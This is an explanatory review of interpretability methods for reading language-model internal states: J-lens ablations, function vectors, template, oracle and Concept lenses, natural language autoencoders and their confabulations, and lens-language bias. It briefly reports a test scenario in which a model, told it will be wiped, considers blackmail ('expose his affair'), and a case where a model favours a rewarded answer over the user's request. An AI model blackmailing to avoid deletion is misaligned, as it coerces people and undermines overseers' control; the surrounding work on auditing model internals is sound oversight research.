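Removing the "France" vector late in the middle band, at 75–92% of the model's depth, made the model less likely to say "France" in answer to either question. Removing it early in the band, at 38–54%, left naming almost unchanged, but the model failed about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid the implied concept. Removing the vector for another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

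So the early "France" representation matters for avoiding the word but not for saying it. Explicit report depended on the vector only at some depths, which complicates the idea that it always depends on the J-space. A token that appears throughout the middle layers may have different effects at different layers, and no effect at some.

### Fourteen tasks with the readable part removed

These experiments each changed one concept or a few related ones. To see which abilities depend on the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed its strongest contents on every task. At each token and in each layer of a chosen range, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the state's component along each. They spared the vector for any token among the ten most likely next tokens in the normal run, because they wanted to disrupt internal reasoning, not just to block the words the model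 was about to write. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but it changed next-token predictions on ordinary text much less. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had inferred from the wider context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist. The ablated model still wrote plausible but more generic continuations.

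The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Five were almost unaffected even by heavy ablation, and seven fell well below the score of an unablated Haiku 4.5, a smaller model:

| Almost unaffected | Badly affected |
|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | Two-step questions |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a given text) | Analogies |
| Classifying sentiment | Translation |
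| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) |
| Finding the odd one out | Summarising |
| | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same school maths problems, from the GSM8K dataset. In one, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and in the other it answered directly. The task with written reasoning was substantially more robust to ablation. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in its J-space. Once the model has written "21 × 2 = 42", it can read 42 from the text when producing later tokens and no longer needs a copy in its J-space.

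The design of the ablation may have exaggerated this difference, because it does not remove likely next tokens. When the model writes out its steps, 42 becomes a likely next token just before it appears, so the ablation leaves it in place there. The ablation can remove 42 when the model answers directly, since 42 is then only an intermediate step.

The two columns may not cleanly separate tasks that use the J-space from tasks that don't. The ablation removes ten vectors, but a typical state has about 25 active ones, so the model may still be using the rest to do a task that seems unaffected. Deleting one word's component can also remove part of another word's if their vectors overlap. In the earlier toy example, the state (2, 0, 5) contained two units of spider and no ant, but the ant vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) overlapped with the spider vector. Deleting the component along ant gives (1.28, −0.96,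 5), which lowers the score for spider from 2 to 1.28. Some tasks may fail partly because of this overlap.

Task format is another possible explanation. All five surviving tasks let the model choose from a short list of labels or from words already in the prompt, while all seven that failed require it to produce the answer itself. MMLU and TriviaQA both test a lot of factual knowledge, yet MMLU survived and TriviaQA didn't. Perhaps recognising an answer needs less of the J-space than producing one, even when the knowledge is the same.

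Format can't explain everything, because writing out reasoning also requires the model to produce a lot of text, and its ability to do so held up fairly well under ablation. A lighter ablation, covering only the first third of the middle band, also reduced the quality of the model's short stories only modestly, though it removed much of their language about feelings and sensations. But the comparison would be more convincing if the same two-step questions appeared in both multiple-choice and open-ended forms.

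### Does "automatic" explain the results?

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that don't depend on the J-space automatic, because many of them resemble things people do without deliberate focus. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automatic processing in a language model. If we adopt that definition, automatic tasks bypass the J-space by definition, and calling a task automatic doesn't explain why it does so.

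A more informative idea in the paper is that the model uses the J-space when the prompt determines which circuit has to receive an intermediate result. Line breaking always uses the width of a line in the same way, so a fixed connection is enough. Few texts require the first letter of the width, so the model has to put the number where an unusual combination of circuits can read it. This account fits the line-width experiment well and explains why the same information should appear in the readout for one task but not another.

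This explanation fits some other results less well. The researchers list one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks, but swapping France for China reliably changed the model's answer about the capital, which is a one-step fact. Under ablation, the model also did badly on TriviaQA, although some of the questions may require more than one step. Saying whether a passage changes language seems no more routine than naming the language, but only naming it depended on the swapped vector.

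The earlier arithmetic prompt, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, raises the same difficulty within a single problem, because swaps worked on the doubling but not on the numbers being added first. Adding 4 and 17 may be automatic while doubling 21 is not, but that would have been hard to predict.

Gurnee and colleagues also traced this calculation with an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how much each part of a computation contributes to later parts. They used J-lens vectors as the named parts and grouped everything else in the state into unnamed remainders. The part for 21 received some input from "seventeen" and from the remainder at the token "17", but nothing from the 4. Most of the influence on the final answer passed through remainders. The researchers call the named parts the "verbalizable skeleton" of the computation, which seems about right.

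They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will use the J-space, and that they chose their examples because the distinction between flexible and automatic processing was clear in those cases. Psychologists can test for automatic processing in people without looking at a workspace, for example by checking whether a second task interferes with it. A comparable test for models might train one on an unusual task until it became routine, then check whether the intermediate steps no longer appeared in the readout.

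Dehaene and Naccache (2026) propose further tests inspired by cognitive neuroscience. They also urge caution about parallels with the human mind, since a language model has a different anatomy and no body or lasting memory of events. The same caution applies to the word "automatic". For now it is a reasonable label for a pattern in the results and has some predictive value when the same information has several uses, but it doesn't explain why a particular task bypasses the lens.

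### Function vectors

Another line of research looks for bypasses by adding something to the model's state and checking whether a lens can read the result. It relies on the fact that models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", a model will usually continue with "Rome", although nothing in the prompt mentions capitals. A function vector is an attempt to isolate what the examples contribute:

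function vector = average state with examples − average state without examples

Researchers then add a multiple of this vector to the state on a new prompt that has no examples:

new state = old state + α × function vector

Suppose the first coordinate of a toy state represents the task and the second represents the country. With examples, France gives (5, 1) and Japan gives (5, −1). Without examples, they give (1, 1) and (1, −1). The two averages are (5, 0) and (1, 0), and the function vector is their difference, (4, 0). It contains the task but no information about either country, because the country coordinates average to zero.

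In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks, including naming capitals, forming plurals, finding synonyms and giving the first letter of a word. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each task and each of eight prompt wordings, Nadaf computed the vector from the last-token states for 15 inputs, with and without five worked examples. He then added the vector to new prompts at different layers and strengths and reported the best result.

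For comparison, he applied the logit lens to the same kinds of prompts without steering. He counted a task as decodable for a model if the first token of the correct answer was among the lens's top ten on more than 10% of prompts at some layer, and as steerable if steering gave more than 10% accuracy.

Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens could see the answer but steering failed. There were only three of these among the 72 combinations of task and model. In ten combinations steering worked but the lens didn't find the answer, in 58 both worked, and in one neither did. These are the ten cases where only steering worked, with the steered accuracy for the best wording of the prompt:

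| Model and task | Correct without steering | Correct with steering | Answer in logit lens's top ten | Found by a nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capital | 8% | 88% | 6% | Yes |
| Llama base, category of a thing | 4% | 40% | 2% | Yes |
| Llama base, first letter | 17% | 46% | 0% | No |
| Llama base, colour | 3% | 48% | 2% | No |
| Llama instruct, first letter | 27% | 96% | 5% | Yes |
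| Gemma instruct, first letter | 41% | 100% | 8% | Yes |
| Gemma instruct, colour | 6% | 90% | 6% | No |
| Mistral instruct, capital | 2% | 54% | 6% | Yes |
| Mistral instruct, colour | 2% | 88% | 7% | No |
| Mistral instruct, synonym | 9% | 44% | 9% | No |

(The second case is borderline. Averaged over all eight wordings, steering reached only 8.5%, which is below Nadaf's own threshold.)

Nadaf concludes that function vectors work as instructions that the model carries out along pathways the logit lens can't decode. When he applied the lens to the vectors themselves, the top tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and almost none were correct answers, even for vectors that gave more than 90% accuracy.

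We would expect a function vector not to contain the answers, because it is an average over different inputs, like the toy vector (4, 0). Whatever is specific to France or Japan should mostly cancel. This leaves open whether the results also show that the model computes an answer where a lens can't detect it.

### Was there an answer for the lens to find?

Nadaf measured decodability on unsteered prompts, and in seven of the ten cases the model itself got less than 10% of them right. If a model isn't going to output "Paris", a lens that doesn't show "Paris" may be describing the model correctly. For capitals in the base Llama model, the lens's best layer was the last one, where the logit lens gives the model's own prediction. Comparing this reading with the accuracy of a steered run doesn't show that the lens missed anything.

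The other three cases all involve first letters, which the unsteered models gave correctly 17–41% of the time. But the lens has to show the right letter as the first new token, while the model gets credit if its answer contains the letter anywhere in up to three tokens. A model that begins its answer with a quotation mark can therefore be marked right when the lens is marked wrong. The model could also get credit by accident if the letter appears inside another word.

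Nadaf did take some readings after steering, which are more relevant. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding the function vector for colours raised the share of correct answers that appeared in the lens's top ten from 1% to 92%. In the base Llama model, the share for capitals did not exceed 8% at any layer after the injection, even though steering produced the right capital 88% of the time with the best wording.

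The Llama result is weaker evidence for a hidden pathway than it first appears, because the lens must agree with the model's prediction at the last layer. If "Paris" isn't in the top ten there, the model normally can't write it as the next token. The answer most likely came later in the output, since Nadaf let the model write up to five tokens and accepted the answer anywhere among them. It may also have started with a different token from the one Nadaf looked for, such as "Paris" without a space in front. A lens applied at the position just before the answer might have shown it.

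### Better decoders and what they missed

Nadaf also tried to rule out the possibility that the logit lens failed because middle layers use different coordinates. He trained a restricted tuned lens that could stretch or shrink each coordinate and add a constant, but couldn't mix coordinates. He recovered the answer with it in only one of 14 cases, under a slightly different count of the cases.

This restriction matters because undoing a rotation requires mixing coordinates. A quarter-turn should change (0, 1) into (−1, 0), but stretching the first coordinate leaves it at 0. Adding a constant could change it to −1, but would also subtract 1 from the first coordinate of every other state. Because the restricted lens can make fewer corrections, we learn less from its failure than from the failure of a lens that could rotate. Nadaf argues the opposite, calling the restricted version conservative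 and its failure the stronger negative result.

He then trained a more powerful probe, a small two-layer neural network, to predict the answers from the unsteered states, and tested it on inputs that weren't in its training data. Since such a probe can succeed by learning which answers are common, he trained a second one with the answers shuffled among the inputs, and counted a success only if the real probe did clearly better.

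The probe found the answer in five of the ten cases. Its strongest result was for first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model. At layer 38 of 42, the correct letter was in the probe's top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the shuffled control and 8% for the logit lens at its best layer. This is good evidence that the state contains information about the letter that the logit lens doesn't show. It doesn't establish that the model uses this information, and a probe with a hidden layer can do some of the computation itself.

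Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder he tried, but three of them involve colours, for which the test could hardly have succeeded. The answers included only about eight colours, so a probe allowed ten guesses could score very well without using any information about the object. In all six models, the real probe scored 82–88% and the shuffled probe scored at least as high. In the base Gemma model, the probe failed the test even though the plain logit lens found the correct colour on 73% of prompts.

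The probe also did badly on some tasks where the logit lens did well. For capitals in the base Gemma model, the lens had the answer in its top ten 93% of the time and the probe never did. The probe learned from a small set of examples and had to predict capitals for countries that weren't among them, while the lens could use everything the model had learned about its vocabulary. So the information may be there even when this probe doesn't find it.

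Nadaf's paper came out in April 2026, three months before the J-lens, so we don't know what that lens would have shown. Some operations do appear in readouts. When Sonnet 4.5 had to find the opposite of "small" in Chinese, both the J-lens and the logit lens showed "opposite" before they showed "big". Gurnee and colleagues report that other researchers have also found function vectors that are interpretable when projected onto the vocabulary. An instruction may therefore be readable, although one without a suitable word would be harder to recognise.

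The ten cases show that a vector that looks meaningless through the logit lens can change a model's behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that the model then computes its answer in a way the readouts miss. A better test would add the function vector and apply the J-lens at every position up to the answer. It would then repeat the run while holding the middle layers' J-space contents at their unsteered values, as in the earlier test with China and France. If the vector still produced the right capitals, the model would have a route to them that doesn't pass through the J-space.

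## Concepts that do not fit in one token

The J-lens has one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary, so its readout can only show a concept's full name if that name is a single token. In a scenario from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* where a model considers blackmail, the top of the readout shows the fragments "black" and "ext" (probably from "extortion"), but not "blackmail". For a question whose unspoken intermediate concept is photosynthesis, the closest token in the readout is "phot". Someone who already suspects blackmail may recognise "black", but "black hole" and "black coffee" start with the same token.

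Combining the tokens doesn't solve this. Gurnee and colleagues tried averaging the scores of a word's tokens, and it didn't help. Averaging the tokens' vectors gives the same result for "black hole" as for "hole black", as Gong, Huang and Wang point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026). Computing a J-lens vector for a whole phrase is also difficult, because the probability of writing "hole" depends on whether the model has just written "black". Researchers would have to sample the start of the phrase before measuring any effect on the rest.

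Gurnee and colleagues expect this limit explains some of their failed swaps, because the model's representation of a concept may not match any single token's vector.

### Concepts without their relations

A larger vocabulary wouldn't show how concepts fit together. If a readout contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can guess that the spider has eight legs, but the list doesn't include that relation. The J-space has the same limitation, because it describes a state as a sum of vectors, and a sum doesn't record roles:

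dog + chases + cat = cat + chases + dog

A list of tokens doesn't show how the concepts relate, which matters most when several relations are plausible. A list with "user", "error" and "hide" could come from a model that plans to hide an error from the user, or from one that suspects the user of hiding an error.

A model that can correctly answer who chased whom must represent roles somehow. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that models organise concepts into relations that a flat list can't show. The weak results of the role probes in *A Bag of Concepts?* also suggest this. A method that shows whole phrases might help with relations as well as with concepts that span several tokens, because a phrase can express a relation.

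### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues' first extension is the template lens described earlier, which is built from average states. It gives a vector to each word on a list chosen in advance. They build each vector in four steps.

1. Ask Claude to write short passages that lead up to the word, such as "blackmail", and stop just before it. The passages vary in topic and style and never contain the word.
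2. Run the model under study on these passages and average its states at the last position. Call this average μ_w.
3. Subtract μ, the average over the passages for all words.
4. Whiten the difference, which means multiplying it by the inverse of the states' covariance matrix Σ.

The result is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. A word's score is the dot product of t_w with the state.

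Whitening gives less weight to directions that vary a lot in all texts. Suppose states have two coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1, and the average state before "blackmail" lies (2, 1) away from the overall average. Whitening divides each coordinate by its variance, which gives (0.02, 1). If a state's score is its dot product with this vector, the state (10, 0) scores 0.2 and the state (0, 1) scores 1. Without whitening, (10, 0) would score 20, although such values are common in all texts.

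The researchers made templates for about 12,700 common words. On the two earlier examples, the template lens showed "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in full. The templates also made new swaps possible. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", but it answered "German" when the researchers swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven template. Swapping the J-lens vector for "tch" with the one for "beeth" did not have this effect.

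They then tested both lenses on 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens found single-token concepts well but did much worse as the concepts got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. A test of 112 swaps showed the same pattern. The two lenses were roughly equal on single-token concepts, and which one did slightly better depended on the set of questions.

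The template lens has several faults. It sometimes shows the answer too early because, like the tuned lens, it is a linear predictor of the model's output. A small set of irrelevant words also ranked near the top for many texts, and the researchers removed them from the list. Even at the last layer, the model's next word was in the template lens's top ten only 67% of the time.

The fixed list is the most serious restriction. Gong and colleagues wrote 2,400 questions with intermediate concepts of two to four tokens and found only 10.8% of these concepts in a list of 12,800 entries. Tripling the list raised the share to 25.7%.

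### The oracle lens

Longer phrases are too numerous to list in advance, so Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model, the oracle, to propose them. They built this oracle lens for Haiku 4.5 in four stages:

1. Train a second model, the reconstructor, to turn a phrase into a vector like those of the template lens.
2. Use it to compute a dictionary of vectors for many phrases.
3. Break states down into a few vectors from this dictionary, and train the oracle to name the matching phrases when it receives a state.
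4. Refine the oracle with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for phrases whose vectors add up to something close to the state. Negative amounts aren't allowed, and the reconstructor no longer changes.

The finished oracle's phrases explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance in states from the assistant's side of conversations. Whitening rescales the states to make every direction vary equally, so we can't compare this figure directly with the J-space's share of ordinary variance, which was at most 10%.

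The phrases can state relations that a list of tokens leaves out. After a user reported taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, one phrase was "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" In the blackmail scenario, the phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". In a piece of faulty code, the phrase "delete keys while iterating" identified the bug.

At most positions, the phrases look like predictions of the coming text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar places, they often read like comments on the situation. In the blackmail scenario, an email announces that an AI system will be wiped. One phrase at the email's timestamp was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the model continue from there, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago", so the phrase was more than a prediction of the next few words. These are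 selected examples, though, and don't show how often such comments are accurate.

### Proposing phrases and checking them against the state

Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens proposes phrases, then scores each one against the model's internal state. This avoids both the fixed list and the compute-heavy training.

The method proposes phrases by taking promising first tokens from the top 100 entries of a J-lens readout. It gives the model each token with the original prompt, and the model completes the token into a concept of up to four tokens. At most 25 candidates remain at each layer.

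To score a candidate such as "black hole", the method inserts the phrase into a fixed text containing an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the statement that the capital of France is Paris. It averages the model's states over that unrelated statement and subtracts the part common to all concepts, which should leave a vector for the concept. It then converts this vector to the layer under study and measures how closely its direction matches that of the state being read, so phrases and single tokens can be ranked together.

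One example prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the answer is "event horizon". The J-lens ranked "black" eighth, and the Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first.

Because the vector comes from the model's processing of a phrase, the researchers could test it on words that already have a J-lens vector. They split 500 such words in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", and the new vector was closest to the original word's vector for 98.0–99.8% of them, depending on the model. Using the first fragment or an average of both instead worked for at most 66.8%.

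They then ran the full method on their 2,400 questions in five open models. They also tried it with the R-lens, the modified J-lens that reads early layers better. The table shows how often the intermediate concept reached the top ten at any middle layer, averaged over the models:

| Method | Normal use | With the right concept added to the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 37% | 89% |
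| Concept Lens with R-lens | 55% | 90% |
| Template lens, 38,400 entries | 22% | 74% |

Both methods are much better at recognising a concept than at coming up with it.

The step that proposes candidates has access to the prompt, so a model could suggest "black hole" by solving the riddle about gravity again, without using the state. When Gong and colleagues removed the first-token clues and let the model propose concepts from the prompt alone, the success rate was still 47% on average, compared with 55% with clues from the R-lens. The scoring step is better evidence about the state. When they kept the candidates fixed and replaced the state with one from a paired question, the right concept was much less likely to rank in the top ten.

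Swaps also support the method. The researchers counted a swap as clean if the new answer entered the model's top ten and the old one left it. Clean swaps occurred in 16–59% of trials with the new vectors, depending on the model and lens, in 1–10% with template vectors, and in under 2% with random ones. This criterion is easier to meet than the one Gurnee and colleagues usually used, which required the top answer to change.

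Some of the phrases name relations too. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent and a self-contradictory version of a puzzle. The Concept Lens favoured "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the self-contradictory one.

The three methods have very different costs. Gong and colleagues compared them on Qwen 3.6 27B, leaving out the cost of fitting a J-lens:

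| Method | Preparation | Time per readout |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 0.05–0.1 GPU-hours | 4.4 seconds for 52 layers |
| Template lens | 20–30 GPU-hours, plus $1,500–2,000 for writing passages | 0.56 seconds for 52 layers |
| Oracle lens | 2,000–4,000 GPU-hours (estimated) | 5.1 seconds for one layer |

The oracle lens requires extra resources, and we don't yet know whether they produce better readings. The only direct comparison used a public version of the lens at a single layer, just before the region where the J-lens usually shows the first token. Every method found less than 3% of the concepts there.

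### Readers that write free text

Other methods have a language model describe a state in free-form text. Researchers write a prompt that asks for a description, replace one token's starting vector with the state they want to read, and let the model answer.

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, do this with an ordinary language model and need little preparation. However, Gong and colleagues cite a study of Patchscopes which found that familiar word associations can override what the inserted state contains. For instance, given a state from a text about a blue banana, the model might describe a yellow one.

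In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a diverse set of tasks to train models to answer questions about a language model's internal states. These activation oracles worked in settings unlike their training and matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests.

But a question also contains hints that a model can use to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own activation oracles and found that simply rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a single narrow dataset, which probably made these problems worse.

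Their main method, the natural language autoencoder, involves no question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a state h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to produce the original state. Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

error = ‖h − reconstructor(text)‖²

Both copies first train on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. Without this step, some runs produced garbled text. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the states of three Claude models.

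This richer output takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the main training phase took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so reading every position becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### How a false description can rebuild a state

Suppose the verbaliser writes "a text about dogs" whenever it receives a state from a recipe, and the reconstructor learns to turn those words into a recipe state. The reconstruction can then be perfect even though the description is false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows that the text identifies the state, but not that it correctly describes what the state does.

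The J-lens leaves much less room for invented content because it only multiplies the state by fixed vectors. It can rank an irrelevant word highly, but it can't generate text that elaborates on that word. The oracle lens falls in between. A trained model produces its phrases, but their vectors come from a reconstructor that can't adapt to the oracle. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this makes the oracle lens less likely to invent content than an autoencoder.

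The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment much like the one with recipes and dogs. The experimenters asked Claude for false statements about each passage and used them to start training an autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B. The trained autoencoder captured 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started from normal summaries, but a judge model rated 99.3% of the first autoencoder's claims as untrue of the text. The autoencoder that started from normal summaries also did badly, with its share of true claims falling from 21% to 7.6% during training.

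One likely reason is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of the description. Claude usually quoted the passage's last word correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and an autoencoder that started only from the paragraph about that word captured 67% of the variance. The model was small and the experimenters used a fifth of the usual data, so the exact rates may not apply to larger systems. According to the same post, 64% of the claims that Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details.

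Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in these descriptions. In one example, the text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description calls him Kristopher Ellis. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, contradicted or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in their own training.

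These percentages probably overstate how often a description is wrong about the state, because a description can correctly report something the model is predicting or inferring that the text doesn't support. The descriptions also contain a lot of real information. From the descriptions alone, a judge model picked the true continuation of a passage out of ten options 97–99% of the time.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder's descriptions of a model's states can contain information that the model didn't report when asked directly. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed more accurately from the descriptions of its own states than from the text itself. Some of this improvement may come from inferences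 added by the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions and is also a full language model.

### Reducing and checking invented content

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to how training scores descriptions. Suppose a state could point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, as all four directions do, so the description doesn't help a reconstructor that has to produce a single vector. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state and trains it to remove the noise. If the copy points somewhere between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to identify the direction as right. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

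Bazzani and Mossing instead had a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this for the last 50 training steps made claims that could be checked against the text substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague. Their results are also a reason not to rely on the reconstruction score, which kept improving with longer training even as the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the methods behind the model's mathematical answers.

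Rewarding accuracy about the text doesn't directly test claims about reasoning the model never wrote down, and those claims are the main reason to use these tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that repeated claims were more often true, so they look for themes that recur over several tokens and then confirm them with other methods.

The researchers also test descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, reconstructed a state from each version and added the difference to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This result, unlike a claim about the text, is evidence that the description captured something the model uses. Šekrst and Geld accept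 that the state affects the choice, but point out that it could represent the task's instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs rather than a belief about rewards.

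## How the choice of lens and reader can mislead

A readout depends on the model's state, the lens that translates it into words, and the person who decides which of those words matter. Unlike an autoencoder, the J-lens can't generate a false paragraph about a state. But two lenses can list different words for the same state, and a reader can draw a false conclusion from a correct list.

### One state, two languages

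The J-lens averages slopes over a set of texts, so its matrix depends on the texts chosen. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, tested how much the language of these texts matters. They fitted one J-lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then applied both to the same states of the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 80 prompts. One Chinese prompt gives Beijing as the capital of China, then asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26, the English-fitted lens ranked "London" first, and the Chinese-fitted lens ranked 伦敦 ("London" in Chinese) first.

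On Qwen, two lenses fitted on different languages disagreed about the top word on 51–80% of prompts across the layers tested. Any change of texts might cause some disagreement, so the researchers also fitted two lenses per language, on separate texts, for a second model, Ministral-3-8B. There, lenses fitted on different languages disagreed on 64–100% of prompts, while lenses fitted on the same language disagreed on only 1–10%. Using 300 texts per lens instead of 100 made little difference on Qwen, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

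The J-lens formula suggests a reason. Strengthening the idea of London makes the model more likely to write "London" later in an English text and 伦敦 later in a Chinese one. A J-lens averaged over English texts includes only the effect on "London".

The fitting method matters too. When He and colleagues kept the English texts and compared the J-lens with a regression lens related to the tuned lens, the top words differed on 49–92% of prompts. (The tuned lens's constant term is an extreme case, since in early layers it supplies most of the prediction without using the state.)

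### Splitting a score into shared features

"London" and 伦敦 name the same city, so two lenses with different top words may still agree about the concept. To check, He and colleagues split up the unembedding, which every lens for a model shares. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of this matrix instead of on the model's states. It rewrites the row for each token v as

row_v = average row + sum over i of z_v,i d_i + remainder

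Here d_i is a direction that many tokens can share, called a readout feature, and z_v,i is how much of that direction the row contains. If h′ is the state after the lens transforms it, feature i adds z_v,i × (h′ · d_i) to the token's score.

Suppose there are three features, for the city, for English and for Chinese. The row for "London" is (3, 1, 0) and the row for 伦敦 is (3, 0, 1). A lens fitted to English turns some state into (2, 1, 0.5), which gives "London" a score of 7 and 伦敦 a score of 6.5. A lens fitted to Chinese turns the same state into (2, 0.5, 1), which reverses the scores. The top words differ, but the city feature contributes 6 of the top word's 7 points in both cases.

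The table shows how often the real lenses gave different top words, and how often the same feature contributed most to both top words. The early layer is 21 in Qwen and 22 in Ministral, and the later one is 26 or 28.

| Lenses compared | Different top word, early | Different top word, later | Same largest feature, early | Same largest feature, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80% | 51% | 26% | 75% |
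| Qwen, English and German | 80% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese | 100% | 66% | 44% | 76% |
| Ministral, English and English | 8% | 1% | 96% | 98% |

An announcement of an earlier version of *Sparse Readout Prism* reported that the same feature dominated under the English and Chinese lenses on 77 of 80 prompts. The revised paper's figures are lower, depend heavily on the layer, and include prompts where both lenses already chose the same word. Where the lenses chose different words, the largest feature matched in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral.

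Sharing the largest feature is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it typically takes 65 to 107 features, depending on the model, to account for 80% of the contributions to a score. Comparing all the contributions gives stronger evidence. Their average similarity was about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, compared with less than 0.10 between different concepts of the same kind and 0.98–0.99 between same-language lenses on Ministral. The English and Chinese lenses therefore usually agree on much of the concept, though less so in the earliest layer tested.

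The decomposition's training gives extra weight to tokens that the model predicts on English Wikipedia passages, so it may describe English words more accurately than Chinese ones. The announcement describes the decomposition as free of any corpus, but this is true only of the texts used for either lens.

### Do models think in English?

When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the J-lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes this as a sign that the model in some sense "thinks in English". Results from He and colleagues weaken that inference. On 39 of their 80 prompts, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English-fitted lens and Chinese with the Chinese-fitted one, though this happened less often with 300 texts. Anthropic fitted its lens on text resembling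 the model's training data, which is probably mostly English, so the lens may be biased towards English words regardless of how the model represents the concept.

The logit lens also tends to show English words in the middle layers, even though it has no fitting corpus. Nanda suggests the readout may also be biased because English tokens are common and so may have longer rows in the unembedding. If the rows for "big" and 大 match a state's direction equally well but the English row is 20% longer, "big" scores 20% higher. Longer rows also lower the score when the match is negative, but a readout shows only the highest-scoring tokens, so those scores don't appear. Nanda also expects the two rows to point in similar directions and to differ mainly by a component that marks the language.

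Anthropic's swap of "big" for "long" changed the Chinese answer, but it doesn't settle whether the model stored the concept in English. The swap formula adds a multiple of the difference between the two words' vectors. Any component the vectors share because both words are English cancels out, which leaves mostly the change of concept. The swap could therefore work equally well if the model stored the concept in no particular language.

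Nanda still thinks that, on balance, the paper's evidence favours English as the default, though he suspects that Chinese models use a mixture. A safer conclusion is that models have representations that are shared by several languages and lie close to English words. Researchers could test the stronger claim, that English is the default, by fitting lenses on several languages and by comparing each token's score with its own usual range, which removes the advantage of long rows. Fitting a lens on 100 texts for Qwen3.5-9B took about 11 hours on a single GPU, so fitting a second one is practical.

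The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can create a similar bias. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens on models converting words from one script to another. Before the target script appeared, the lens often showed pieces of the word in Latin letters. The researchers illustrate this with Llama-2-13B because its vocabulary has single tokens for the characters of Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Newer models such as Llama-3 split these characters into bytes, so someone reading their intermediate layers can recognise a word in Latin letters but could easily mistake the same word in Devanagari for noise. A fairer comparison would use only scripts that the vocabulary covers equally well.

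### What the R-lens changes

Two lenses can also differ when they use the same texts. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection, contains a J-lens and an R-lens for each of eight models. The lenses in each pair use the same 25 texts and target layer, and differ only in how their gradients are computed.

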